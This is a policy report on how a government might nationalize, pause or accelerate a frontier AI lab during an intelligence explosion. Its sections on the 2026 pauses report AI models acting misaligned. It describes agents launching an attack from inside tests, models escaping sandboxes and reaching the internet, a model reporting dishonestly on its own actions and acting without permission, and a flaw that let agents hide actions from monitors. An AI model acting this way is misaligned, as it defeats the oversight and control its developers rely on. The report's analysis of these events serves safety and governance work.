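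Officials can probably get most of what they want without taking over the lab. A government worried about cyberweapons and stolen weights could control those risks and leave the company's commercial products alone. The Cairo Review predicts that government control will grow in stages. The government would first get information about new models, then attach conditions to their use, and then bring the companies into classified work and give itself priority access to their computers. It would consider seizing a company only if those measures failed or a crisis struck.

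Washington has already become more comfortable with this kind of influence. The White House has stakes in 20 private companies, by a contested count from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026 the defense secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it might be better for a government project to build AGI, though he thought this unlikely on the current path (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*).

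The gradual path depends on having enough time. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards tighter control: a model that crosses a dangerous threshold, such as doing research on its own; a jump in capability that officials learn about too late; military dependence on the technology; and a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough. A government that discovered an intelligence explosion inside a company would face the first two at once. The case for expecting partial control is therefore weakest in the situation this report examines, although the practical obstacles to full ownership would be just as large.

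### What eleven forecasters and policy experts expected

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop held to estimate the probabilities of these outcomes. The participants were six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Some of the experts had worked at the Defense Department, the CIA or the public-sector divisions of large AI companies.

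The group estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system that would let leading researchers on algorithms work ten times as fast. Participants assumed that someone in the United States would build this system by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if officials decided when training started and stopped, and the government acquired the finished model and was free to use it as it chose.

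Participants first made private estimates and wrote down their reasons. They then saw one another's anonymous answers, along with data on 35 earlier American technologies, and gave final estimates after a discussion. This let them learn from each other without having to agree, so the organisers could average the answers without claiming a consensus.

The average estimate was 34%. The policy experts were more inclined to expect a government project, at 40%, than the forecasters, at 28%. Participants also divided the total among five routes:

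| Route to a government-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A consortium of several labs | 14% |
| One company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government lab from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization partway through the work | 4% |
| One company under legal compulsion | 3% |

The two routes that force a company to hand over control add up to only 7%. Participants thought that the public and industry lobbyists would oppose such measures, and that employees might quit. They also doubted that the government would act in time. They gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the system if a government project built it.

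These numbers are rough. The average 90% confidence interval for the main estimate ran from 11% to 61%, and the discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. A simple model based on historical data gave a higher estimate of 59%. It gave equal weight to five categories, including very large projects, where governments had led 78% of those in the sample, and past AI developments, where they had led only 23%.

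The 4% for nationalization covers only cases where officials took over before the system reached the tenfold threshold. If they learned about it afterwards and seized the finished model, the workshop would have counted the project as private. The 4% is therefore not the chance that a government would seize a company after discovering an intelligence explosion. Three participants thought it more likely that the government would acquire a system once it existed and officials understood its importance, a scenario much closer to the one considered here.

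### An emergency takeover, step by step

If officials decide to act that night and the law allows it, their first job is to find every copy of the new model's weights. Copies may exist on the training computers, in backups and on the machines that run the company's internal research. Some of those machines may belong to a cloud provider such as Amazon, so guards at the company's headquarters would not be enough. Officials would block large outgoing transfers, preserve the security logs and put guards at each data centre. If the AI systems might be misaligned, officials would also have to cut off the systems' access to networks and administrator accounts. Guards could not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents launched it from inside the company's tests.

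Officials would next decide who keeps access. A short list protects the weights, but leaving out the engineer who understands the training software could make the systems harder to control. Aschenbrenner expects that the core team will eventually face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in secure government rooms, and have less freedom to leave. In the first few days, officials would have to rely on quicker checks, and could require two people to approve any copying of the weights. They would also need a rule for researchers who are not US citizens, since excluding them all could remove much of the team overnight.

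The staff would then need reasons to stay. They would want to know who was paying them, what would happen to their shares and whether they could object to military uses. The government could guarantee salaries and the value of shares for a few months. It would have a harder time reassuring people who had joined because they distrusted government control of AI.

The last decision is who may order the systems to do something and who may refuse. Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. To avoid repeating that, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's most important officials. Confirmation could take months, so a temporary commander would need to be in place from the first hour. Otherwise, whoever runs the guards and the access list would control the systems by default. Naming the temporary commander in advance, and giving someone outside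 the chain of command the power to halt the systems, would make the rest of the takeover much safer.

### What a takeover could break

A lab is hard to seize because much of its value is in people's heads. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a leading lab, explains that no fixed recipe produces the best models. A few researchers know why an earlier training run failed or which odd result to trust, and they can change employers easily because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Many are already rich enough to ignore a pay offer. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars and, in jhallard's judgment, still did not regain a place among the leading labs.

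jhallard imagines a conflict in which the government slowly increases its pressure on Anthropic. At first people only work less hard, and a model that officials demanded takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four senior researchers leave within a month, probably starting with alignment researchers who object to the order. Their teams need new leaders, investors worry that the state will seize the technology, and the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government rescues it in return for board seats. By then the company is no longer one of the leaders.

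Much of the harm in this thought experiment would happen too slowly to matter during an emergency of a few weeks. Investors and customers could leave without stopping that month's research, but losing four alignment researchers would weaken the safety checks immediately. A government that wanted to slow the research might accept a less productive lab, but if it took control to beat a rival, the lost productivity could defeat its purpose.

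Foreign staff present a similar trade-off. If Harris and Harris are right about how many researchers are Chinese nationals, removing them would reduce the risk of spying by staff but also remove much of the lab's expertise. One workshop participant feared that military control could keep foreign nationals out of the project altogether. Screening people individually would keep more of them, but it takes time, and some would leave for other labs or countries while they waited.

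The government would need roughly $1.2 trillion to compensate Anthropic's owners in full, if the company is valued like other leading labs. Fortune (2026) put its annualized revenue at close to $47 billion in May 2026, and jhallard estimates that investors value the leading labs at about 25 times revenue, which suggests the $1.2 trillion figure. That is about a sixth of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends each year. If OpenAI cost the same, buying both companies would take about a third of a year's budget.

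These values are illustrative, and a court might choose a very different one. The threat of seizure would lower the value of the shares, so the owners and the government would argue over which day's price to use. Ackerman proposes paying nothing, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A security takeover would be far cheaper because the owners would keep the company, though they could still claim for lost business. Sanders's tax also avoids a cash payment, but Congress would have to pass it.

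Adam Thierer objects to state control of AI companies, whether the state owns them outright or holds a small share. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition shows people which technologies work. Once the state owns part of an AI company, he argues, officials start choosing which firms to support and which uses are acceptable, and he fears this would harm both free speech and innovation. He prefers general taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry quoted by Buntz, adds that foreign customers would distrust a partly state-owned American company, as Americans distrust China's Huawei.

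Thierer's argument is persuasive against permanent ownership, but less so against guarding a set of weights for 60 days, since the government need not choose products or favour one company over another during a short security takeover. If ordinary rules did not already exist, the government could not write and enforce them in that time. But governments do not always give up emergency powers, and a company could not take back secrets it had shared with the state. As with a joint committee, an expiry date that only Congress could extend would address part of his concern.

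### If the researchers are no longer needed

The threat of resignations protects a lab only while the lab needs its researchers. jhallard admits this protection may not last, because every leading company is trying to automate its research. A company with 15 executives and largely automated research would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable people and can collapse under pressure, since governments know how to replace directors and pressure individuals. jhallard therefore thinks a patient government might do better to wait.

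If an intelligence explosion reached the point where AI systems did almost all the research, officials could seize the weights and computers, lose most of the staff and still have a working project. The 2026 evidence from Anthropic shows a lab well short of that point, since people there still direct the work. Even a fully automated lab would need people to check it. Fifty researchers might do little to speed up the research but be the only people able to notice that a model had hidden something from its operators.

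Those employees can also refuse orders, and the most serious objection to a takeover that no longer needs them is that it would remove this check. Jordan Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that institutions often obey the law partly because their staff might refuse an unethical task or tell the public about it. A fully automated institution loses both restraints. Fisher also doubts that laws alone could control an executive branch with superintelligence, and wants stronger oversight and enforcement, partly with the help of AI.

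Aschenbrenner uses the same fact to argue against private control, warning that a chief executive with an automated lab might be able to overthrow the government without any help from the company's employees. But the danger is no smaller if a president controls the systems. Aschenbrenner trusts the state more because it has checks, such as generals who refuse illegal orders. An AI system that did the generals' work would remove that check unless its designers had built it to refuse illegal orders too. Before the government took over the systems, officials would need to decide which orders would still require a person's consent, and make sure that the president could not simply replace everyone who refused.

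## The case for ordering a pause

A takeover changes who commands the AI systems, but the systems can still go on building their successors. Supporters of a pause want that work to stop until someone has checked what the systems are doing. An order to "pause AI" would be too vague, because the company could obey it by delaying a product while the intelligence explosion continued internally.

### What the order would have to stop

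An order that stops only releases keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and careless customers, but changes nothing inside the lab. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a report that OpenAI still hoped to train the same base model further and build later GPT-6 models from it. The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 also restricted access to finished systems.

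Stopping training goes further, because it keeps the company from finishing a stronger model. But copies of its existing models could keep looking for better training methods and testing them in whatever small experiments the order allowed. When training resumed, the company would have a stock of improvements to apply all at once.

Stopping the internal deployment of AI systems for AI research halts the feedback loop that drives an intelligence explosion. People could still do research, but only at human speed. A pause order therefore has to cover this use of AI. It should probably cover large training runs too, since the company could otherwise use what its systems had already discovered to build a stronger system.

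| Work the order stops | What continues inside the lab | How officials could check |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Training, and research by the newest models | Watch the company's products and ask partners who get early access |
| Training | Research by existing models | Compare power use and computer schedules with what the company declares, and visit data centres |
| Internal deployment for AI research | Research by people, and any training they run | Read access logs, sample the models' work, and station people among the staff |

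A large pretraining run, in which a model learns to predict text, keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, which is hard to hide from inspectors who can see the electricity meter and the list of jobs on the computers. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is easier to disguise because the chips spend much of their time running copies of the model as it attempts tasks, which looks much like serving customers. Inspectors would have to find out whether the company was updating the model's weights afterwards.

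Internal deployment is the hardest to check because the same chips can serve customers and researchers. Chan and colleagues' figures imply that OpenAI could run about 20 million research tasks a day. If inspectors missed 1% of that capacity, the models could still do 200,000 a day, so measuring total computer use would not be enough. Inspectors would need logs that link each request to an employee and a project, and they would have to read a sample of the requests. Employees could also use the company's public product from a personal account, so the order would have to forbid that.

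Logs can be wrong, and AI systems may be able to alter them. Making the newest model unusable is safer than relying on logs. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted an unreleased model and restricted researchers' access (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A government could require the same and keep one of the two keys needed to decrypt the model, so that the company couldn't run it alone.

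### Who wants a halt, and who wants the ability to call one

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, makes the most far-reaching case for a pause. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that companies are on course to build superintelligence with little understanding of how it works and no reliable way to control it. They think the default outcome is a loss of control, which would probably lead to human extinction.

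Barnett and Scher want governments to begin by building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work on demand. Governments would need to monitor the specialised chips that AI depends on, evaluate what developers were building, enforce restrictions and prepare emergency plans. The world could then move to a short-term pause, followed by a long moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems. The moratorium would last until researchers had good reason to believe that work could resume without a catastrophe, which might take decades.

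They compare this path with a US government project that races to build advanced AI first. They rate the moratorium as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium risk for locking in a bad political order. They rate the government project as high risk in all of these categories except misuse. These ratings are their own judgments, and other people would rate the risks differently. They also admit that a moratorium would be hard to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is "not a complete strategy."

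On 4 June 2026, Anthropic asked for something more limited, which was for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Anthropic expected to use this option itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sets out its conditions. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, each able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree beforehand on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

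On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. Some were more worried. OpenAI's Leo Gao compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for labs to slow the race together, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

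In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, and he expected progress to feel fast even then. But in a second essay on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. He also believes that safe AI is possible, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His proposed law would still let regulators block training and internal deployment as well as commercial releases, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

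He also wants limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the field before using it for research to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every leading lab wait 60 to 90 days.

The growth model used by Chan and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the delay such a wait would cause. In their example, software quality doubles nine times in about 17 months, and the last doubling takes only about 15 days. If each doubling requires one new model, a 14-day wait for each model would add about four months in total, and a 60-day wait would add about 18 months. The longer wait would matter most near the end, when the systems could otherwise produce a new generation every couple of weeks. These are upper estimates, because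 older models could keep doing research during the wait.

The clearest demand for an immediate stop came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every AI lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused.

Discovering an intelligence explosion would probably narrow the disagreement between people who want a halt and people who want only the ability to call one. Those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were especially worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than anyone could understand or control. If officials found exactly that, many signatories would presumably support using the tools for a halt, but nobody has finished building them.

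### What OpenAI stopped

The companies' own pauses in 2026 are the best available evidence of what happens when a large lab stops some of its work. Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work job by job.

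On 18 August OpenAI went further, announcing a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Many jobs involving the new Astra model also had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure computers, and it moved safety research first. But some Astra training already met the new standard and continued.

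Before resuming work, OpenAI required stronger barriers around code written by models, and monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that gave tools to its stronger models. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

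OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it halted both reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models. Both resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During those 11 days OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it restarted. It said in a statement carried by The Tribune that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which does not mean that no way existed.

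Outsiders could confirm very little of this. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

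The September pause came closest to halting the feedback, because it covered internal use. But it applied only to OpenAI's most capable models, so older ones could have gone on helping with research. It also didn't hold the company back for long, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out 47 days after the restart. The next day, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow the pace of releases, but it didn't estimate by how much.

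### What Anthropic stopped

On 19 August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some work and had already resumed most of it under new safeguards. Fortune (2026) describes one of these safeguards, a system that monitors a model as it works, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape its test environment and alerts a person.

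In November Anthropic announced a different kind of delay, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January, at least six weeks later. Amodei said no incident had prompted this, and that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the weights. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and then more than 100 others. It also built restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

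Anthropic kept selling its products and using its existing models for research. The critic Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining start, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had also already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something.

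These cases show that a big lab can stop important work for days or weeks and start again without collapsing. They are much weaker evidence about a compulsory pause, because each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and neither was giving up an intelligence explosion that might have put it years ahead.

### If only one lab stops

Amodei says that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stops everything for 60 days would keep a 30-day lead if it started 90 days ahead, but would fall 15 days behind if it started 45 days ahead. The new leader might be less careful and might have no government inspectors. Anthropic made the same argument in June, saying that a pause by one lab would change which lab was ahead without giving society the chance to decide what to do.

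The companies say that holding back has already hurt their competitive position. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says its training pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. Amodei says Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Both companies benefit from looking responsible, so they have a reason to emphasise these losses. But a company that expects to be the only one stopped has a reason to hide an intelligence explosion from the government.

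Supporters reply that one order should cover every leading lab. The labs would stop on the same day, so none would lose its place to another, and a company that reported its own discovery would suffer no more than its competitors.

An order would also solve a legal problem that the companies can't solve among themselves. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Felstead explains that a court could condemn a formal pause agreement without considering whether it made people safer. In 1978 engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition endangered the public, and the Supreme Court refused to allow that defense. The features that make a pause work, such as commitments, notifications and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. But if a law required every lab to stop once its models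 crossed a specified threshold, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

Officials would still have to decide which labs count as leading. OpenAI has proposed common capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki admits that the scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. In an emergency, it would be simpler to name the companies and add others as officials learned more.

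A US order could not stop a lab in China. Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this as the reason America can't pause at all. If Amodei is right that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind, a 60-day pause would use up between a sixth and a third of the American lead.

### Money, staff and stolen weights

An order that lets companies keep selling their existing products would leave most of their income intact at first. Investors might still panic, because they have bet on much better models. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market depends on hopes for AI. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, its shares rose by about 7%, though index funds had to buy the stock that day. Investors could react very differently to a government-imposed pause with no known end date.

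Employees would have plenty to do during a 60-day pause, since the tests and repairs need people who understand the systems. Some might prefer to work at a company that had slowed down. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he thought it and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". A pause of a year or more would be much harder on a lab, because researchers who wanted to build new models might leave for countries where they could. An order covering every American lab would at least stop them from doing that work at a domestic competitor.

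The weights would be as valuable to a thief during a pause as before it. They might even be more valuable, because a stolen model stays up to date while the developer isn't improving its own models. If Harris and Harris are right that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading lab, this is a serious objection to a pause.

But a model is easier to protect when nobody is using it. The company could delete spare copies, encrypt the rest and disconnect the computers that hold them. These steps would not achieve RAND's level 5 protection in two months, but they would leave fewer people and machines for a spy to exploit. A pause therefore needs to include at least part of a security takeover.

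### A 60-day pause with written restart conditions

A pause can also delay the danger without reducing it. During a 60-day pause, chips would still arrive and people would still have new ideas, so the company might restart with more computing power and the same unsafe system. Whether the pause achieves anything depends on how people use the time and what they have to prove before work resumes.

Suppose officials find that one company's newest model is doing most of the company's AI research, at five times the ordinary pace, and that the safety test results are ambiguous. They order a 60-day pause in which every leading US lab must stop training new frontier models and stop using AI systems for AI research. Customers keep the products they already have. Over the 60 days, the company that was furthest ahead gives up about 300 days of ordinary progress.

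Safety researchers would need an exemption, because nobody can examine a model that is completely switched off. They could run it on isolated computers, with inspectors approving each experiment. Without that approval, the exemption could become so broad that the pause has little effect. Anthropic, for example, exempts alignment and security work from its 14-day wait but decides for itself which work qualifies.

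The order would state the restart conditions from the first day. Several could come from what the companies already did in 2026:

| Condition | Evidence required | Could the company meet it in 60 days? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't escape its computers | Outside testers use AI agents to attack the system and find no open route | Probably, since OpenAI repaired many flaws in 11 days |
| Monitors catch forbidden actions | Testers stage such actions, and the monitors stop them in time | Probably |
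| The company knows what the model has influenced | A list of the code, training data and grades it produced for other models | Only if the company kept good records |
| The weights are harder to steal | A count of every copy, a short access list and restricted computers | Partly |
| The model is aligned | A safety case that outside reviewers accept | Perhaps not |
| Officials can keep up after the restart | Trained inspectors on site and a limit on the speed of research | Only with preparation |

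The record of the model's influence matters because a misaligned model could pass its flaws to other models. In September OpenAI recommended that developers be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's output, such as data it generated or work it graded, so that they can undo the effects. OpenAI also wants several senior managers, each with a veto, to review the safety argument for a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A government could add its own reviewer, also with a veto.

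The first five days would be for finding copies of the model, cutting off access and preserving the logs. Outside testers would then have until about day 30 to attack the defences, question the model and trace its work. The company would make repairs until day 50 while the testers tried again. Officials would use the last ten days to read the evidence and decide. METR's review of Anthropic took 78 days, so to meet this schedule officials would need testers who already knew the company.

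The conditions have to be precise enough for outsiders to tell whether the company has met them. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and says it will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". It hasn't explained what those safeguards would be (Engadget, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). If a government wrote its order that loosely, the company and the inspectors could argue on day 60 about what it meant.

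Work could restart in steps. Once the defences and monitors had passed their tests, the labs could resume human-led training. If that went well, they could let a limited number of copies of older models help with research. The newest model would be the last allowed to help, and the labs would have to wait between finishing each successor and putting it to work.

The order also has to specify what happens if nobody can agree by day 60. A company could just wait for the deadline if everything restarted automatically, but if everything stayed off, officials could ban AI research indefinitely by doing nothing. One solution is to let the general limits on training and older models expire unless Congress renews them, but keep the newest model off until it meets the conditions. That might take years if Hastings-Woodhouse is right that nobody can yet write a full safety case for such a model.

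## The case for speeding up to stay ahead of a rival

Supporters of speeding up think the greatest danger is that a hostile government builds superintelligence first, so a government that finds an intelligence explosion at home should speed it up. A 60-day pause would use up part of America's lead over China, and they would rather use those 60 days to get further ahead.

### Why a small lead could become a large one

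Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leading company, two months later. In the growth model used by Chan and colleagues, the rival starts less than half a doubling of software quality behind. Each doubling is quicker than the last, so the same two-month lag comes to span more doublings. When the leader finishes its ninth doubling, the rival has only just finished its sixth, and the leader's software is eight times as good.

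This is the best reason to hurry, but the advantage might not last. If progress levelled off, the rival would reach the same point two months later, and if it stole the weights it could catch up at once. To stay ahead for good, a country might have to use its better systems to hold the rival back, through cyberattacks, economic pressure or threats. In AI 2027, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort. Anyone who argues for a lasting advantage should say which of these steps they would accept.

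A lead also has defensive uses. OpenAI argues in a letter about computing power that each new generation of models has become much better at both threatening and defending critical infrastructure. A country that gets the stronger model first could fix weaknesses in its power grid and banks before anyone else could attack them with a similar model.

Supporters also doubt that a rival would be as careful. A loss of control in China could harm everyone, and Americans would have no say over how Chinese developers tested their systems. But this argument assumes that the American lab is careful, which officials would have to check. It also fails if nobody can control such a system, because then it would hardly matter who built it. Harris and Harris accept that superintelligence may be uncontrollable, even though they want America to gain a lasting advantage over the Chinese Communist Party.

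Racing already has some official support. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the administration's position

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has led the Super Intelligence Force since Trump created it in October 2026. In an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high". He said that coming second would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would better equip the country to deal with them, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and Securities and Exchange Commission chair with no background in the technology industry.

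He had rejected a pause a few days earlier, saying it made no sense to back away while other countries kept developing AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he compared AI to aviation, where the government promoted both flying and safety. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes, but a government couldn't count on learning from a first loss of control over AI, because it might be impossible to reverse.

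Clayton's colleagues on the force are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its charter requires it to assess AI's risks, review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and recommend better ways to respond using existing powers (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). It must also avoid overregulation that could stifle innovation. The force has no statutory authority of its own (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

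The force adopted its charter at its first meeting, in mid-October. It also asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton is responsible for developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Those plans could include an emergency plan for an intelligence explosion, though the force does not seem to have announced one.

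Its 120-day report is due in early February 2027. It had apparently published no interim findings by 3 December, when members met the six companies that signed the White House Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they set. By 31 December the companies are to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor. By 31 January they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. None of these steps limits how fast a company's AI systems may improve their successors.

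Trump took a similar line in November. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" and said the government had to be careful with its "bad elements". But he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. Neither he nor Clayton was discussing an intelligence explosion, and discovering one might change their minds. Still, their remarks suggest that the president would initially favor speeding up, and that officials who wanted a pause would have to persuade him.

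### What the government could speed up, and how soon

New power plants and data centres would come too late. OpenAI (2025) told the White House that a shortage of electricity threatened America's lead in AI, and that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 alone. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants special zones on federal land for very large computing clusters and exemptions from environmental review. It also wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to speed up production of data centre parts. A president could sign such orders in a day, but most construction would take months or years. An exemption could help within weeks only if a data centre was nearly finished and waiting for a permit.

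The government could provide contracts and classified information within weeks, or sooner if the company already works for it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a flexible defence contract with a "DX" rating, which means suppliers fill its orders before other customers'. Classified data might make the models better at military tasks, but it would probably do little for AI research. Intelligence about the rival's progress could be more useful because it would help officials judge how large the lead was.

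Some measures protect a lead without adding to it, and a government could start them almost immediately. In the scenario, the White House tightens controls on chip exports, orders OpenBrain to cut back its internet connections, and wiretaps its employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. Stolen work would speed up the rival too, so it makes sense to take these measures first.

More computers would help the lab most. In AI 2027, each copy of Agent-4 thinks about 50 times as fast as a person. But all the copies together speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times, because the lab doesn't have enough computers to run the experiments.

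The scenario's White House has a plan in case America's lead is in danger. It could use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from companies that have fallen behind and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. DeepCent, its Chinese rival, has 10%. China would struggle to match this increase, since Huawei will probably produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, according to an estimate Feith (2026) gave the Senate.

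In the slower ending, OpenBrain gets the computers because the other companies' leaders cooperate. They don't sue, and they accept token payments. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that taking the computers from unwilling companies would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". In the story, the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power, but OpenBrain could not use all of it even with full cooperation, because 20 of those 70 percentage points are in small clusters, run critical services or would be too hard to gather and secure.

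A real government would have to deal with different owners. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It says that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the total, and that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from such companies. A cloud company can change which customer uses its chips without moving them. If the owners agreed, the lab could probably start using some extra chips within days, though securing the sites and adapting its software could take weeks. But other customers, including competing AI labs, already rely on those chips, and those labs' safety researchers would lose computing power too.

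Pooling also puts more power in one place. The group behind AI 2027 has since proposed spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios.

### Racing without limit, or racing to slow down later

People who support speeding up can disagree about what should happen next. Some want to keep racing until the rival gives up or can no longer catch up. The reasoning behind this view is that the United States couldn't be sure China had slowed down too, so it would have no choice but to race. Choussat and Khoja (2026) describe this reasoning in order to dispute it in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*.

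Another argument for speeding up is that a lead would leave time for safety work. The leader could stop to test and repair its systems until the rival had almost caught up. Aschenbrenner's case for a national project relies partly on this idea.

Figures from AI 2027 show what a sprint might achieve. In August 2027, OpenBrain's research runs at 25 times the ordinary pace and DeepCent's at 10 times. DeepCent is two months behind, so at its current speed it needs 600 days' worth of ordinary progress to reach OpenBrain's present level. If both paces stay the same, that gap grows by 15 days' worth of progress every day. The last column of the table shows what happens if DeepCent doubles its speed at the end of the sprint.

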